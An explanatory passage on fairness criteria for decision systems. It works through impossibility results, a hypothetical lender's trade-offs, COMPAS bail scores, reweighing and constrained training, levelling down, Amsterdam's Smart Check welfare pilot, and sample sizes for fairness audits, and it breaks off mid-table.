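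*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had assembled its data, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it lowers precision but barely changes the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. A harder problem is that police never identify many offenders. Chouldechova notes that in 2015 they solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people counted as false positives had probably reoffended. If police catch offenders more often in one group, the comparison between groups is also unreliable.

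If the figures are accurate, the gap in false positive rates could have serious effects. Suppose a court gave 12 months in jail to everyone with a higher-risk rating and no jail to anyone else. Among defendants who were not going to reoffend, Black defendants would serve 5.4 months on average and white defendants 2.8 months. Chouldechova shows that under any rule of this kind, this difference in average sentences equals the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the extra jail time given for a higher-risk rating.

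### Why equal precision conflicts with equal error rates

Chouldechova also showed that some gap in error rates is unavoidable when groups have equal precision but different base rates. To follow her argument, suppose our lender approved 67.5% of the people in each group who would repay, and 90% of the people it approved in each group did repay.

Group A has 600 repayers, so the lender approves 405 of them. For precision to be 90%, it must also approve 45 people who default, which is 11.25% of A's 400 defaulters. In group B, it approves 270 of the 400 repayers and 30 of the 600 defaulters, or 5%. The false positive rate is higher in A because A has more repayers to approve, which means more mistaken approvals at the same precision, and fewer defaulters to divide those mistakes by.

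With p as the base rate, the same steps give

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate.

If precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups, only the first factor can differ. It is 1.5 in A and 0.67 in B, so A's false positive rate must be 2.25 times B's. The only exceptions are when the lender approves nobody who would repay, or approves nobody who would default, which makes both false positive rates zero.

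The lender can therefore equalize any two of the three rates and has to accept a gap in the other.

| What the lender equalizes | What differs (A, B) |
|---|---|
| Precision at 90%, true positive rate at 67.5% | False positive rate: 11.25%, 5% |
| Precision at 90%, false positive rate at 3.3% | True positive rate: 20%, 45% |
| True positive rate at 53.3%, false positive rate at 8.9% | Precision: 90%, 80% |

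The lender can't achieve the top row with its present score, because approving 270 repayers in B would mean also approving more than 30 defaulters. The middle row is possible but unattractive, because the lender would turn away most of the reliable borrowers in A just to match a percentage.

If COMPAS had to have the same precision (59%) and false positive rate for Black defendants as it has for white defendants, it would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend, up from 28%. Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group.

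### Why calibration conflicts with equal average scores

A lender can't avoid the problem by reporting scores and leaving the decision to somebody else, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They require calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups for people who would repay, and the same average score in both groups for people who would default. Our lender's score is calibrated but fails the other two conditions.

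| Average score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| People who would repay | 75.7% | 63.5% |
| People who would default | 36.5% | 24.3% |
| Everyone | 60% | 40% |

A perfect score would give 1 point to every repayer and 0 to every defaulter. Compared with that, the lender's score gives A's repayers 146 points too few in total and A's defaulters 146 too many. The two totals must be equal because a calibrated score averages to the group's base rate. In B, the totals also happen to be 146, but the shortfall is spread over 400 repayers instead of 600, so each repayer in B loses more on average.

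In general, let x be the average score of repayers and y the average score of defaulters. Calibration requires px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to

y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p).

The right-hand side is 1.5 in A and 0.67 in B. If x and y were the same in both groups, the left-hand side would have to equal both numbers, which is impossible unless the lender predicts everybody perfectly (y is 0 and x is 1).

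If the base rates were equal, all three conditions could hold, even for a useless score that gave everyone the same number. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their result applies to any method of producing scores. A panel of loan officers who wrote down a probability for each applicant would face the same conflict.

### Why equal selection rates conflict with equalized odds

Under equalized odds, the gap in selection rates between our two groups is (T − F) × 20 points, where T is the true positive rate and F is the false positive rate. Demographic parity requires the gap to be zero, so T must equal F, which means that a person who would repay has the same chance of a loan as a person who would default.

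Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give the example of a bank that preselects mortgage applications from experienced workers, 33% of whom would repay on time, and young workers, 10% of whom would. In each group, it preselects 30% of those who would repay on time and 30% of those who would not. The bank satisfies both statistical parity (also called demographic parity) and equalized odds, but its selection is no better than chance at identifying who would repay on time. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on demographic parity, which many legal and professional frameworks use.

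Demographic parity at every threshold also conflicts with calibration. It requires scores to have the same distribution, and therefore the same average, in both groups, but calibrated scores must average 60% in A and 40% in B. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that even perfect prediction does not remove this conflict.

### How much room the theorems leave

The proofs are about exact equality, which nobody achieves in real data. Kleinberg and colleagues show that meeting their conditions even approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but how near depends on how large a gap people will tolerate. Chouldechova finds that allowing even a small difference in precision between groups makes a wide range of error rates possible.

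If our lender satisfies equalized odds and approves repayers at six times the rate of defaulters, precision differs by 10 points between the groups. With a better score that raised the ratio to 18, precision would be 96% in A and 92% in B, a gap many people would accept. COMPAS is much less accurate. Among all the defendants in ProPublica's data, those who reoffended were only 1.94 times as likely to have a higher-risk rating as those who didn't. If that ratio held for both races, precision would be 67% for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants, a much bigger gap than the actual one.

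Smola and Smola also work out the smallest gaps a decision rule can have. Take the gap in selection rates and add the gap in true positive rates or in false positive rates, whichever is larger. The total must be at least

gap in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate),

using the rates for either group. Our lender's original rule has a total of 47.5 points, while the formula requires only 11.25. Its equalized-odds rule has a total of 8.9 points, exactly the minimum for a rule with those rates. So the lender can't blame all of its original gaps on mathematics. It could reduce them a great deal, though its profit would fall from 390 to 267.

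Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, looked for a compromise that keeps calibration and equalizes average scores between groups only for people with one outcome, such as those who would repay. Their method randomly picks some members of the group with the more accurate scores and replaces their scores with that group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated but carry less information.

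To bring the average score of A's repayers down to B's 63.5%, our lender would have to give 78% of A's applicants a score of 60% in place of their own. It would then approve only the 101 top-band applicants in A who happened to keep their scores. Repayers in the two groups would have equal average scores, but only 15% of those in A would get a loan, compared with 45% in B. Among defaulters, the gap in average scores would grow from 12 points to 30. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no method does better when a developer already has the best calibrated scores available. They suggest that in practice it may be best to choose either calibration or equal error rates.

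In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie (2025) checked every combination of seven common criteria for yes-or-no decisions. When base rates differ, any two of these criteria can hold together, but only five sets of three can, and no set of four can.

| Three criteria that can hold together | What this involves when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Equal true positive rates, equal precision, equal ratio of false negatives to false positives | False positive rates are higher in the group with the higher base rate |
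| Equal false positive rates, equally reliable refusals, equal ratio of false negatives to false positives | True positive rates are higher in the group with the higher base rate |
| Equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, equal accuracy | The lender is right about repayers as often as about defaulters |
| Equal precision, equally reliable refusals, equal accuracy | Approvals are right as often as refusals |
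| Equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, demographic parity | Decisions are unrelated to the outcome |

Criteria "can hold together" if suitable numbers exist, even if no developer can build a score good enough to reach them. The bottom row is useless in practice. Still, the list shows that the impossibility results rule out less than is often claimed. Someone who wants equal opportunity and equal precision can ask for both, as long as they accept unequal false positive rates.

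Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria can certify that a system is fair. Each criterion they consider compares averages in two groups, such as the share of people above a threshold. Two groups can match on every average in the list and still differ on an untested one, such as the share above a threshold that lies between two tested thresholds. This can happen even if base rates are equal.

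The result seems less alarming than it sounds, because it shows only that some measurable difference may remain, and that difference needn't be unfair. The result also depends on scores or features that can vary in unlimited ways. With only three bands, like our lender's, two groups with the same shares in the top and middle bands have identical score distributions. In the COMPAS data, Smola and Smola found that the remaining difference was too small to measure after only two criteria. But they chose those two criteria for capturing the most variation in the data, and people may care about others.

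Some gaps between groups don't come from conflicts between criteria. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) shows that a system trained on limited data can do badly on a small group even when a perfectly fair and accurate rule exists. A model that is too simple to capture one group's patterns will keep making mistakes about that group however much data it has. More data can help with the first problem and a better model with the second, so a developer shouldn't cite the impossibility theorems to excuse either. The theorems also treat base rates as fixed, although a decision rule can change them by changing how people behave.

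### A procedure for choosing

Defrance and De Bie describe two tools, the Fairness Compass and the Aequitas toolkit's Fairness Tree, that guide developers through the choice with a series of questions. They insist that the choice is ethical, and that performance can narrow the options but shouldn't determine which one is chosen. The questions below draw on the evidence and arguments about each criterion.

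1. Is the outcome record reliable? If it isn't, the best response is to repair it or find a better outcome to predict. If nobody can do that, demographic parity is the main criterion that still works as a check.

2. What caused the gap in base rates? If the score uses group membership as a shortcut, the developer should look for features closer to the outcome. If the gap is real and comes from past injustice, somebody has to decide whether this decision-maker should help to correct it or whether a grant or a tax would do so better. The case for a different standard for each group depends largely on the answer.

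3. Who bears each kind of error? If the main harm is refusing people who would have done well, true positive rates matter most. If it is punishing people who would have done nothing wrong, false positive rates do. Precision matters when a wrong selection hurts the person selected, as a default hurts a borrower. Calibration matters when a judge or doctor has to read the score and weigh it against other information.

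4. Is the number of places fixed? If it isn't, the decision-maker can close a gap by selecting more people from the group with the lower rate, which avoids levelling down. If it is, each extra place for one group comes from the other.

5. What does the law allow? The law often forbids a method without forbidding the goal. A US lender can't set different thresholds by race or sex, but it can collect better information about all its applicants. It makes sense to check this early, since it may rule out several options.

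The number of places available can change the ethics of a choice considerably. Under its original rule, our lender makes 650 loans. If it had money for exactly that many, it could equalize true positive rates, at 55%, only by taking 82 loans from A's top band and giving them to B's middle band. Of the 82 people in A who lost a loan, 74 would have repaid, compared with 41 of the people who replaced them. With more money, the lender could equalize the rates by giving B extra loans without taking any from A.

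### Lending

Suppose groups A and B are races, and an audit confirms that our lender's records are accurate. Part of the gap in base rates comes from past exclusion, though nobody can say how much. The number of loans isn't fixed, applicants are hurt both by wrongful denials and by loans they can't repay, and federal law forbids the lender to use race.

This supports using a calibrated score with one threshold for everybody. The lender should still measure true positive rates if it can, because a low rate shows where better information would help most. Suppose bank statements revealed exactly which middle-band applicants would repay. The lender would approve 175 more people in each group, and the true positive rates would rise to 97% in A and 89% in B. The gap would shrink from 22.5 points to 8, and the lender would earn an extra 350. Reading all 700 statements would be worthwhile if each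 one cost less than 0.5. But the gap in selection rates would stay at 25 points, so the lender still wouldn't achieve demographic parity.

People who accept all these facts can still disagree about who should pay for past exclusion. One person might want the lender to equalize true positive rates using its present score, which would cost 180 and first require a change in the law. Another might prefer public grants to borrowers, because this lender didn't create the problem alone.

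### Bail

The outcome record is much less reliable here, because policing is uneven and detained defendants have no outcomes to record. Arrests for violent crime are probably more reliable than arrests for minor offences, and courts keep their own records of missed hearings.

A false positive jails someone who would have done no harm, while a false negative may lead to another crime. There is no obvious way to weigh the two. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false positive. A court that wanted to minimize total harm would detain everyone with a risk above 28% if the ratio were 2.6, and above 6% if it were 15. The choice of ratio could affect more defendants than the choice between fairness criteria.

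A cautious court might use a score that is calibrated by race and sex, restrict it to outcomes that officials record fairly evenly, and monitor false positive rates. It could also make mistakes less harmful by responding to a high score with help getting to court instead of jail. Unequal false positive rates would then be much less troubling. Chouldechova notes that some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending.

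Smola and Smola suggest that equal error rates may matter most in criminal justice. On that view, innocent people of every race should run the same risk of being jailed. Others hold that defendants who pose the same risk should get the same decision, but a court may have to give up that principle to equalize error rates. The evidence from Broward County can't be used to determine which principle is more important. US courts would also apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding standard of review, to thresholds that differ by race.

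### Medical screening

Suppose a disease affects 2% of one group and 1% of another. A test detects 90% of cases in both groups and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people in both, so equalized odds holds. Chouldechova's formula implies that precision must differ between the groups. In the first group, 27% of the people flagged have the disease, compared with 15% in the second.

Few people would call this test unfair. Doctors can take the difference into account when they explain a result, and a follow-up scan can show who is ill. Demographic parity would make little sense as a goal, because one group has twice as many cases to find. It is more important to check whether the test misses a larger share of cases in one group. Checking this requires diagnoses to be equally complete in both groups, which is doubtful if members of one group see a doctor less often.

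The choice becomes harder when scans are scarce. Suppose the clinic tests 10,000 people from each group. The test flags 670 people in the first group, 180 of whom are ill, and 585 in the second, 90 of whom are ill. The clinic can do only 670 scans. If it knows only each person's group and test result, it will find the most cases, 180, by scanning everyone flagged in the first group, but it will miss every case in the second. A lottery among everyone flagged would give ill people in both groups the same chance of a scan and find about 144 cases. People can reasonably disagree about whether that equal chance is worth missing 36 more cases.

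## Building a system that meets the chosen criterion

A developer can work towards a fairness criterion before, during or after training. *Pre-processing* changes the data, *in-processing* changes the training objective, and *post-processing* changes how the trained model's scores become decisions.

| Approach | What the developer changes | Needs control of training? | Needs each new applicant's group? |
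|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Weights or labels in the training data | Yes | No |
| In-processing | The goal of the training | Yes | No |
| Post-processing | The threshold for each group | No | Yes |

All three normally require knowing the group of each person in the training data. Narla (2026) points out in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* that developers often don't control the training. A vendor may retrain the model on its own schedule, or supply predictions without revealing how it built the model. A lender in that position can only adjust thresholds, and US law forbids it to set them by race or sex.

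### Reweighing the training data

The best-known pre-processing method is *reweighing*, which Kamiran and Calders described in 2012. It leaves every record as it is but makes some count for more than others during training. According to *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), each weight is the share of people the developer would expect in a combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. *ABCinML* (2022) writes the same thing in counts, which simplify to

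weight = (people in the group × people with the outcome) / (everyone × people with both).

Our lender has 1,000 applicants in each group, and 1,000 of the 2,000 would repay. If group and repayment were unrelated, each combination would contain 500 people.

| Combination | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers in A | 600 | 500 | 0.83 |
| Defaulters in A | 400 | 500 | 1.25 |
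| Repayers in B | 400 | 500 | 1.25 |
| Defaulters in B | 600 | 500 | 0.83 |

With these weights, both groups have a base rate of 50%, so group membership on its own no longer helps predict repayment. In the earlier example of a lender that knew only its applicants' addresses, residents of the north scored 58% and residents of the south 42%. After reweighing, everybody scores 50%, because address predicted repayment only by revealing group membership.

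For our main lender, though, reweighing has almost no effect. The top band's score falls from 90% to 88.5%, the middle band's stays at 50% and the bottom band's rises from 10% to 11.5%. The lender still approves only the top band, and the 25-point gap in selection rates remains. The bands predict repayment within each group, and reweighing doesn't remove that information.

If the model also had group as an input, the weights would lower the score of A's middle band to 40% and raise B's to 60%, although half the people in both bands repay. A lender with a 75% threshold would make the same decisions as before. One with a 55% threshold would start approving B's middle band, which would raise B's selection rate from 20% to 55% while A's stayed at 45%. So the same weights can leave the gap in selection rates unchanged or reverse it, depending on the threshold.

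Reweighing also requires a training method that can use weights, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) describes the alternative of drawing a new training set at random so that records with high weights appear more often.

### Constraining the training

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, build the criterion into the training itself. The developer looks for the model with the fewest errors among those whose gap between groups is below some limit. To do this with ordinary training software, they combine the two aims in one quantity:

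error + λ × (gap − allowed gap).

Here λ is a penalty for exceeding the limit. The method resembles a game in which one player picks a model to make the total small and the other picks λ to make it large. For demographic parity with two groups of equal size, it works roughly like this:

1. Train a model without any penalty and compare the groups' selection rates.
2. If A's rate is too high, add a charge for approving anyone in A and an equal credit for approving anyone in B.
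3. Train a new model that counts these charges and credits as part of its error.
4. Compare the rates again, raise or lower the charge, and repeat.
5. Stop when neither a different model nor a different charge would change the total by more than a small tolerance.

The result is a collection of models. For each new applicant, the system picks one of them at random and follows its decision.

The method can also minimize other kinds of loss, so suppose our lender uses it to maximize profit. A top-band loan earns 0.6 on average. While the charge is below 0.6, each new model approves all of A's top band. Once the charge passes 0.6, the next model refuses the whole band, A's selection rate falls to zero, and the charge comes down again. The models keep alternating until about four in nine of them approve A's top band. On average, the lender makes 200 loans in each group, for a total profit of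 240.

The finished system doesn't need an applicant's group as an input, but this example works only if the models' other inputs distinguish the groups. If the only input is the score band, the lender can equalize selection rates only by approving the same share of the top band as of the bottom band, and the most profitable way to do that is to lend to nobody. In real data, other features usually reveal group to some extent and models can use them, which creates the problem Lipton and colleagues found when a blind hiring method favored people with long hair.

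Agarwal and colleagues compared their method, constrained training, with three others on data about income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. Most of the methods greatly reduced the gaps between groups with little loss of accuracy. Reweighing often left substantial gaps. Adjusting thresholds after training removed the gaps almost completely but sometimes caused more errors than constrained training. Changing the labels of training examples close to the threshold often left larger gaps and caused more errors than the alternatives. Constrained training also lets a developer choose how large a gap to allow. However, it can't enforce calibration or equal precision, because those criteria compare people who received the same score or decision, and each new model gives those scores and decisions to different people.

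### What each criterion costs the lender

Our lender can meet each criterion in the most profitable way, or in the most profitable way that takes no loans from A.

| Criterion | How the lender meets it | Approved in A | Approved in B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One threshold | 450 | 200 | 390 |
| Equal opportunity | Most profitable | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| Equal opportunity | Nobody in A loses a loan | 450 | 380 | 210 |
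| Equalized odds | Most profitable | 356 | 267 | 267 |
| Equalized odds | Nobody in A loses a loan | 483 | 384 | 119 |
| Demographic parity | Most profitable | 200 | 200 | 240 |
| Demographic parity | Nobody in A loses a loan | 450 | 450 | 140 |

The most profitable way to meet equal opportunity is the levelling down described earlier, in which the lender refuses 150 top-band applicants in A and gives B no new loans. The most profitable way to meet demographic parity also gives B no new loans, and it leads to 250 refusals in A. The most profitable way to meet equalized odds does give B new loans, but it takes more loans from A than it adds in B.

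This happens because refusing a good risk is cheaper for the lender than accepting a poor one. To lower A's true positive rate by one percentage point, the lender refuses six repayers and loses about 4 in profit. To raise B's rate by one point, it has to make eight more loans in the middle band to reach four more repayers, and those loans lose 8 in total. Software that closes the gap in the most profitable way will therefore cut A's loans.

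Protecting A's loans can also lead to odd decisions. To meet equalized odds without refusing anyone in A's top band, the lender's best option is to make about 33 loans in A's bottom band, 30 of which default, just to raise A's false positive rate to B's.

### Levelling down and how to avoid it

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) find in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness methods cause levelling down, their term for losses to the better-treated group that aren't needed to help anyone else. If a lender had money for exactly 650 loans, moving some from A to B would not count as levelling down, because B could get more loans only if A got fewer.

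They trace the problem to criteria that require two numbers to be equal without setting how high they should be. Developers then choose the most accurate model that makes the numbers equal. Reversing the model's least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, so the method reverses some of these in both groups, in opposite directions.

One example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases in Black patients than in white patients. A developer could first flag more Black patients whose results are uncertain, which would find more cancers but also lead to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remained, the developer could close it by flagging fewer white patients. The system would then miss more cancers in white patients without finding any more in Black patients.

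The researchers also ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In each case the gap narrowed partly because the better-treated group did worse. Users could easily miss this, because fairness reports usually give the size of the gap rather than the rate in each group. An earlier computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues found that most methods improved equal opportunity by finding fewer positive cases in every group.

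Some philosophers think equality is good in itself, so they believe levelling down improves matters in at least one respect. Levelling down can also be useful as a protest. Benton County in Oregon once stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that case because the county meant the measure to be temporary and to help the excluded couples. They doubt that developers who level down usually have any such plan, or even know they are doing it.

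Their alternative is a *minimum rate constraint*, which requires every group to reach a certain rate but lets the rates differ. If a regulator set a minimum true positive rate of 60%, our lender would keep its decisions for A unchanged and make 120 loans in B's middle band, for a profit of 270. A minimum of 67.5% would lead to the same decisions as the second equal-opportunity rule in the table. Cutting A's loans would not help the lender comply in either case.

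Mittelstadt and colleagues tried a minimum selection rate on the Adult data, a standard set of US census records used to predict income. As they raised the minimum, the rate for women rose until it matched the rate for men, and then both rose together. For a given gap between the two rates, this approach usually reduces accuracy more than ordinary methods do.

Minimum rates make more sense for cancer screening than for loans. An unnecessary scan does limited harm, but half of the 120 extra borrowers in B would default. Better data would prevent these defaults. If the lender could tell from bank statements who in B's middle band would repay, it could reach the 60% minimum with 60 extra loans and profit from all of them.

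### The best any method can do

In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove that there is a limit to how far any method can reduce these drawbacks. The limit depends only on the applicants, the gains and losses from each decision, and the measure of fairness. For any given level of fairness, the best rule sets a threshold for each group, whether the developer adjusts the data, the training or the decisions.

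The argument is simplest for selection rates. Suppose a rule approves one member of B and refuses another who is more likely to repay. Swapping the two decisions keeps B's selection rate the same and raises the lender's expected profit. The lender can repeat such swaps until it approves only the members of B most likely to repay, which is what a threshold does.

Our lender loses at least 6 in profit for each percentage point it cuts from the gap in selection rates. With a gap of 15 points, it could therefore earn up to 330. If a competing system had the same gap but earned only 300, an auditor would know that a better one was possible. This comparison could help in US discrimination cases, where a court may ask whether a less discriminatory alternative would have served the decision-maker equally well.

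Wilms and Heitz then compared separate thresholds for each group with an existing in-processing method on the Adult data. They trained a model on 5,000 records, without group as an input, and tried 10,000 pairs of thresholds on another 40,222. The best pairs were more accurate than the in-processing method at the same level of fairness. Although the in-processing method did not take group as an input, when it reduced the gap, its effect was like lowering the threshold for one group and raising it for the other. The legal doubts that Lipton and colleagues raised about blind methods would also apply to this method.

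The best rule can also be very strange when some favourable decisions harm people. Wilms and Heitz simulate a case that could describe a treatment that saves people who have a disease and harms those who don't. The fairness goal is to equalize the average benefit in two groups. For all but the largest gaps between the groups, the most efficient rule treats the people in one group who are *least* likely to have the disease. In the simulation, the decision-maker gains 1 from treating a sick person and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one, while the patient gains or loses 1. For each unit of patient benefit removed, the decision-maker loses 1 by refusing someone who is certainly sick and 1.25 by refusing someone with a 75% chance of being sick. So when the decision-maker has to lower a group's average benefit, it loses least by refusing the patients who need treatment most. It is hard to imagine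 a hospital adopting this rule knowingly, but one that looked only at the average benefit could adopt it by accident.

The theorem covers criteria that produce a single measure of fairness. It doesn't cover equalized odds, which requires two rates to match at once.

### Results on eight data sets

Narla tested post-processing with Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a widely used tool, in eight evaluations using data about reoffending, income, law school, consumer loans, farm loans, health care and school grades. Two of the evaluations use the law-school data, so there are seven independent sources. Narla trained up to three kinds of model on each and measured the largest gap in selection rates between any two groups, before and after requiring demographic parity.

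| Gap before the adjustment | Number of models | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 to 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

In one law-school model, the gap fell from 35.1 points to 3.0. In one farm-loan model, it rose from 0.9 to 3.1.

The five failures among large gaps probably reflect problems with the measurement more than with the method. Four came from data with tiny groups, such as the reoffending test set, which had seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When Narla dropped groups with fewer than 30 people, the gap narrowed in all four. The fifth was a model of school grades that had effectively memorized its training data, so thresholds chosen on that data didn't work for new students. The original method had widened the gap from 23.5 points to 36.3, but choosing thresholds on records not used in training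 narrowed it to 0.7.

The evidence for the warning about small gaps is weaker. It comes from four models built on two sets of loan data, and the three increases ranged from 0.1 to 2.2 points. Still, a developer whose system is already close to parity has little to gain from adjusting it.

The loss of accuracy varied widely. On the law-school data, three models closed about 96% of the gap. One lost 1 percentage point of accuracy, while the others lost 15 and 16.

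The consumer-loan results show why a developer should look at the rates themselves as well as the gap. One model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the adjustment, the ratio was 0.97. But the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%, although only 20% defaulted. A lender using these predictions would have refused many more people at every income. The fairness requirement may not account for all of this increase, because the tool also switched to a goal that gives more weight to catching defaults, and Narla did not test the two changes separately.

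### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to do nearly everything a careful developer should. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with real problems.

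Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained the model and had the city run tests on its data. They described the tests in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and told the story of the project in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The model used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had judged more than half of those cases worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that these judgments were partly subjective.

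The city measured fairness by the share of all members of each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The false positive rate instead divides the number of people wrongly flagged by the number of group members who had done nothing to justify an investigation.

| Measure, original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
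| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group (the city's criterion) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

These figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch were worth investigating, at least according to the labels. With these base rates, the model could meet the city's criterion even if innocent people in one group were more likely to be flagged than those in the other. If it had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, it would have flagged 26% of the innocent Dutch applicants and 34% of the innocent non-Dutch ones.

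In 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which developers rarely do. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

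The developers then reweighted the training data. Among cases worth investigating, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and did the reverse among the other cases. This nearly equalized the share of people wrongly flagged in the two groups. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people. The theorems rule out equality on every measure, but better predictions can still shrink several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such trade-offs between criteria mathematically guaranteed.

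The city's internal tests also suggested that the new model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city reported in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data-protection officer approved the project, but in March 2022 a council representing welfare recipients asked the city to stop it. The council argued that checking every applicant with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality might still leave migrant women, or those in certain postal codes, worse off.

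In mid-2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications worth investigating. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

The extra investigations likely occurred because most of the training cases were worth investigating, which led the model to overestimate how common such cases were. A higher threshold would probably have helped. Nobody has explained the reversed bias. Chance may account for some of it in a pilot of this size, and the live applicants may have differed from the people in the training data.

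Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown so much bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The people involved drew different conclusions. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser, said the city would not use AI again to assess welfare applicants. De Zwart thought the city had asked the wrong question, and suggested using an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

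Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping was also a choice, because applications then went back to caseworkers whom the city's own test had found to be biased. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times. The failed pilot was a good reason not to use this model, but the caseworkers' decisions need the same scrutiny.

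## Testing a system for group differences

An auditor who sees the results before choosing a test can usually find one that the system passes or one that it fails. So the auditor should first write down which decision to test, which groups to compare, which criterion to apply and how large a gap to tolerate. The auditor then collects the data, estimates each gap and its uncertainty, looks for larger gaps in smaller groups, and reports every comparison, including those that showed no gap.

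The choice of which decision to test matters because applicants often face several in a row. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits seven stages of hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that uses a vendor's software to search for and shortlist candidates. Men and women did about equally well overall, but the audit found substantial disparities that were not visible in the totals. The agency also lacked key information about how the software matched candidates to jobs.

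If an auditor chooses which groups to compare after seeing the results, the comparison can show a gap that is due only to chance. Suppose a system selects 50% of people in each of five groups, and an auditor samples 100 people from each. The highest and lowest rates in the sample will be about 12 percentage points apart on average. Narla therefore calculated ratios between pairs of groups chosen in advance, such as the poorest and richest quarters of borrowers.

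Researchers often tolerate a gap in selection rates of up to 10 percentage points, which Narla describes as a convention without legal force. It makes more sense to set the tolerance by the harm involved, since a 10-point gap may be acceptable when deciding who sees an advert but not when deciding who goes to jail.

### How many people an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to compare our lender's true positive rates across groups and will tolerate a gap of 10 percentage points. The auditor needs a sample of people who would repay, including some the lender refused, so suppose again that refused applicants borrow elsewhere and a credit bureau accurately records whether they repay.

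A sample gives only an estimate of the gap. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √( r_A(1 − r_A)/n_A + r_B(1 − r_B)/n_B ),

where r is a group's true positive rate and n is the number of repayers sampled from it. If the auditor drew many samples and added this margin on both sides of each estimate, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true gap. For an estimated gap of 22.5 points, the range depends heavily on the sample.

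| Repayers from A | Repayers from B | Margin | Range for the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 24 points | −1 to 46 | There may be no gap |
| 100 | 100 | 13 points | 9 to 36 | There is a gap, but it may be within the tolerance |
| 200 | 200 | 9 points | 13 to 32 | The gap exceeds the tolerance |

The smaller sample largely determines the margin of error. With 20 repayers from B, the margin would be about 22 points even if the auditor checked every repayer in A. Only 40% of B would repay, so the auditor has to look up about 250 applicants from B to find 100 repayers.

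A system shouldn't pass just because the auditor had too little data to find a problem. Even if the sample showed no gap, the auditor would need about 170 repayers from each group to rule out a gap of more than 10 points. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) compares ways of calculating the range of plausible gaps and allows "inconclusive" as a result, alongside correct and incorrect conclusions. An auditor with only 20 repayers from group B should report an inconclusive result and ask for more data.

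### Passing for race and for sex but failing for both together

Suppose the lender has equal numbers of men and women in each group and approves them at these rates.

| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
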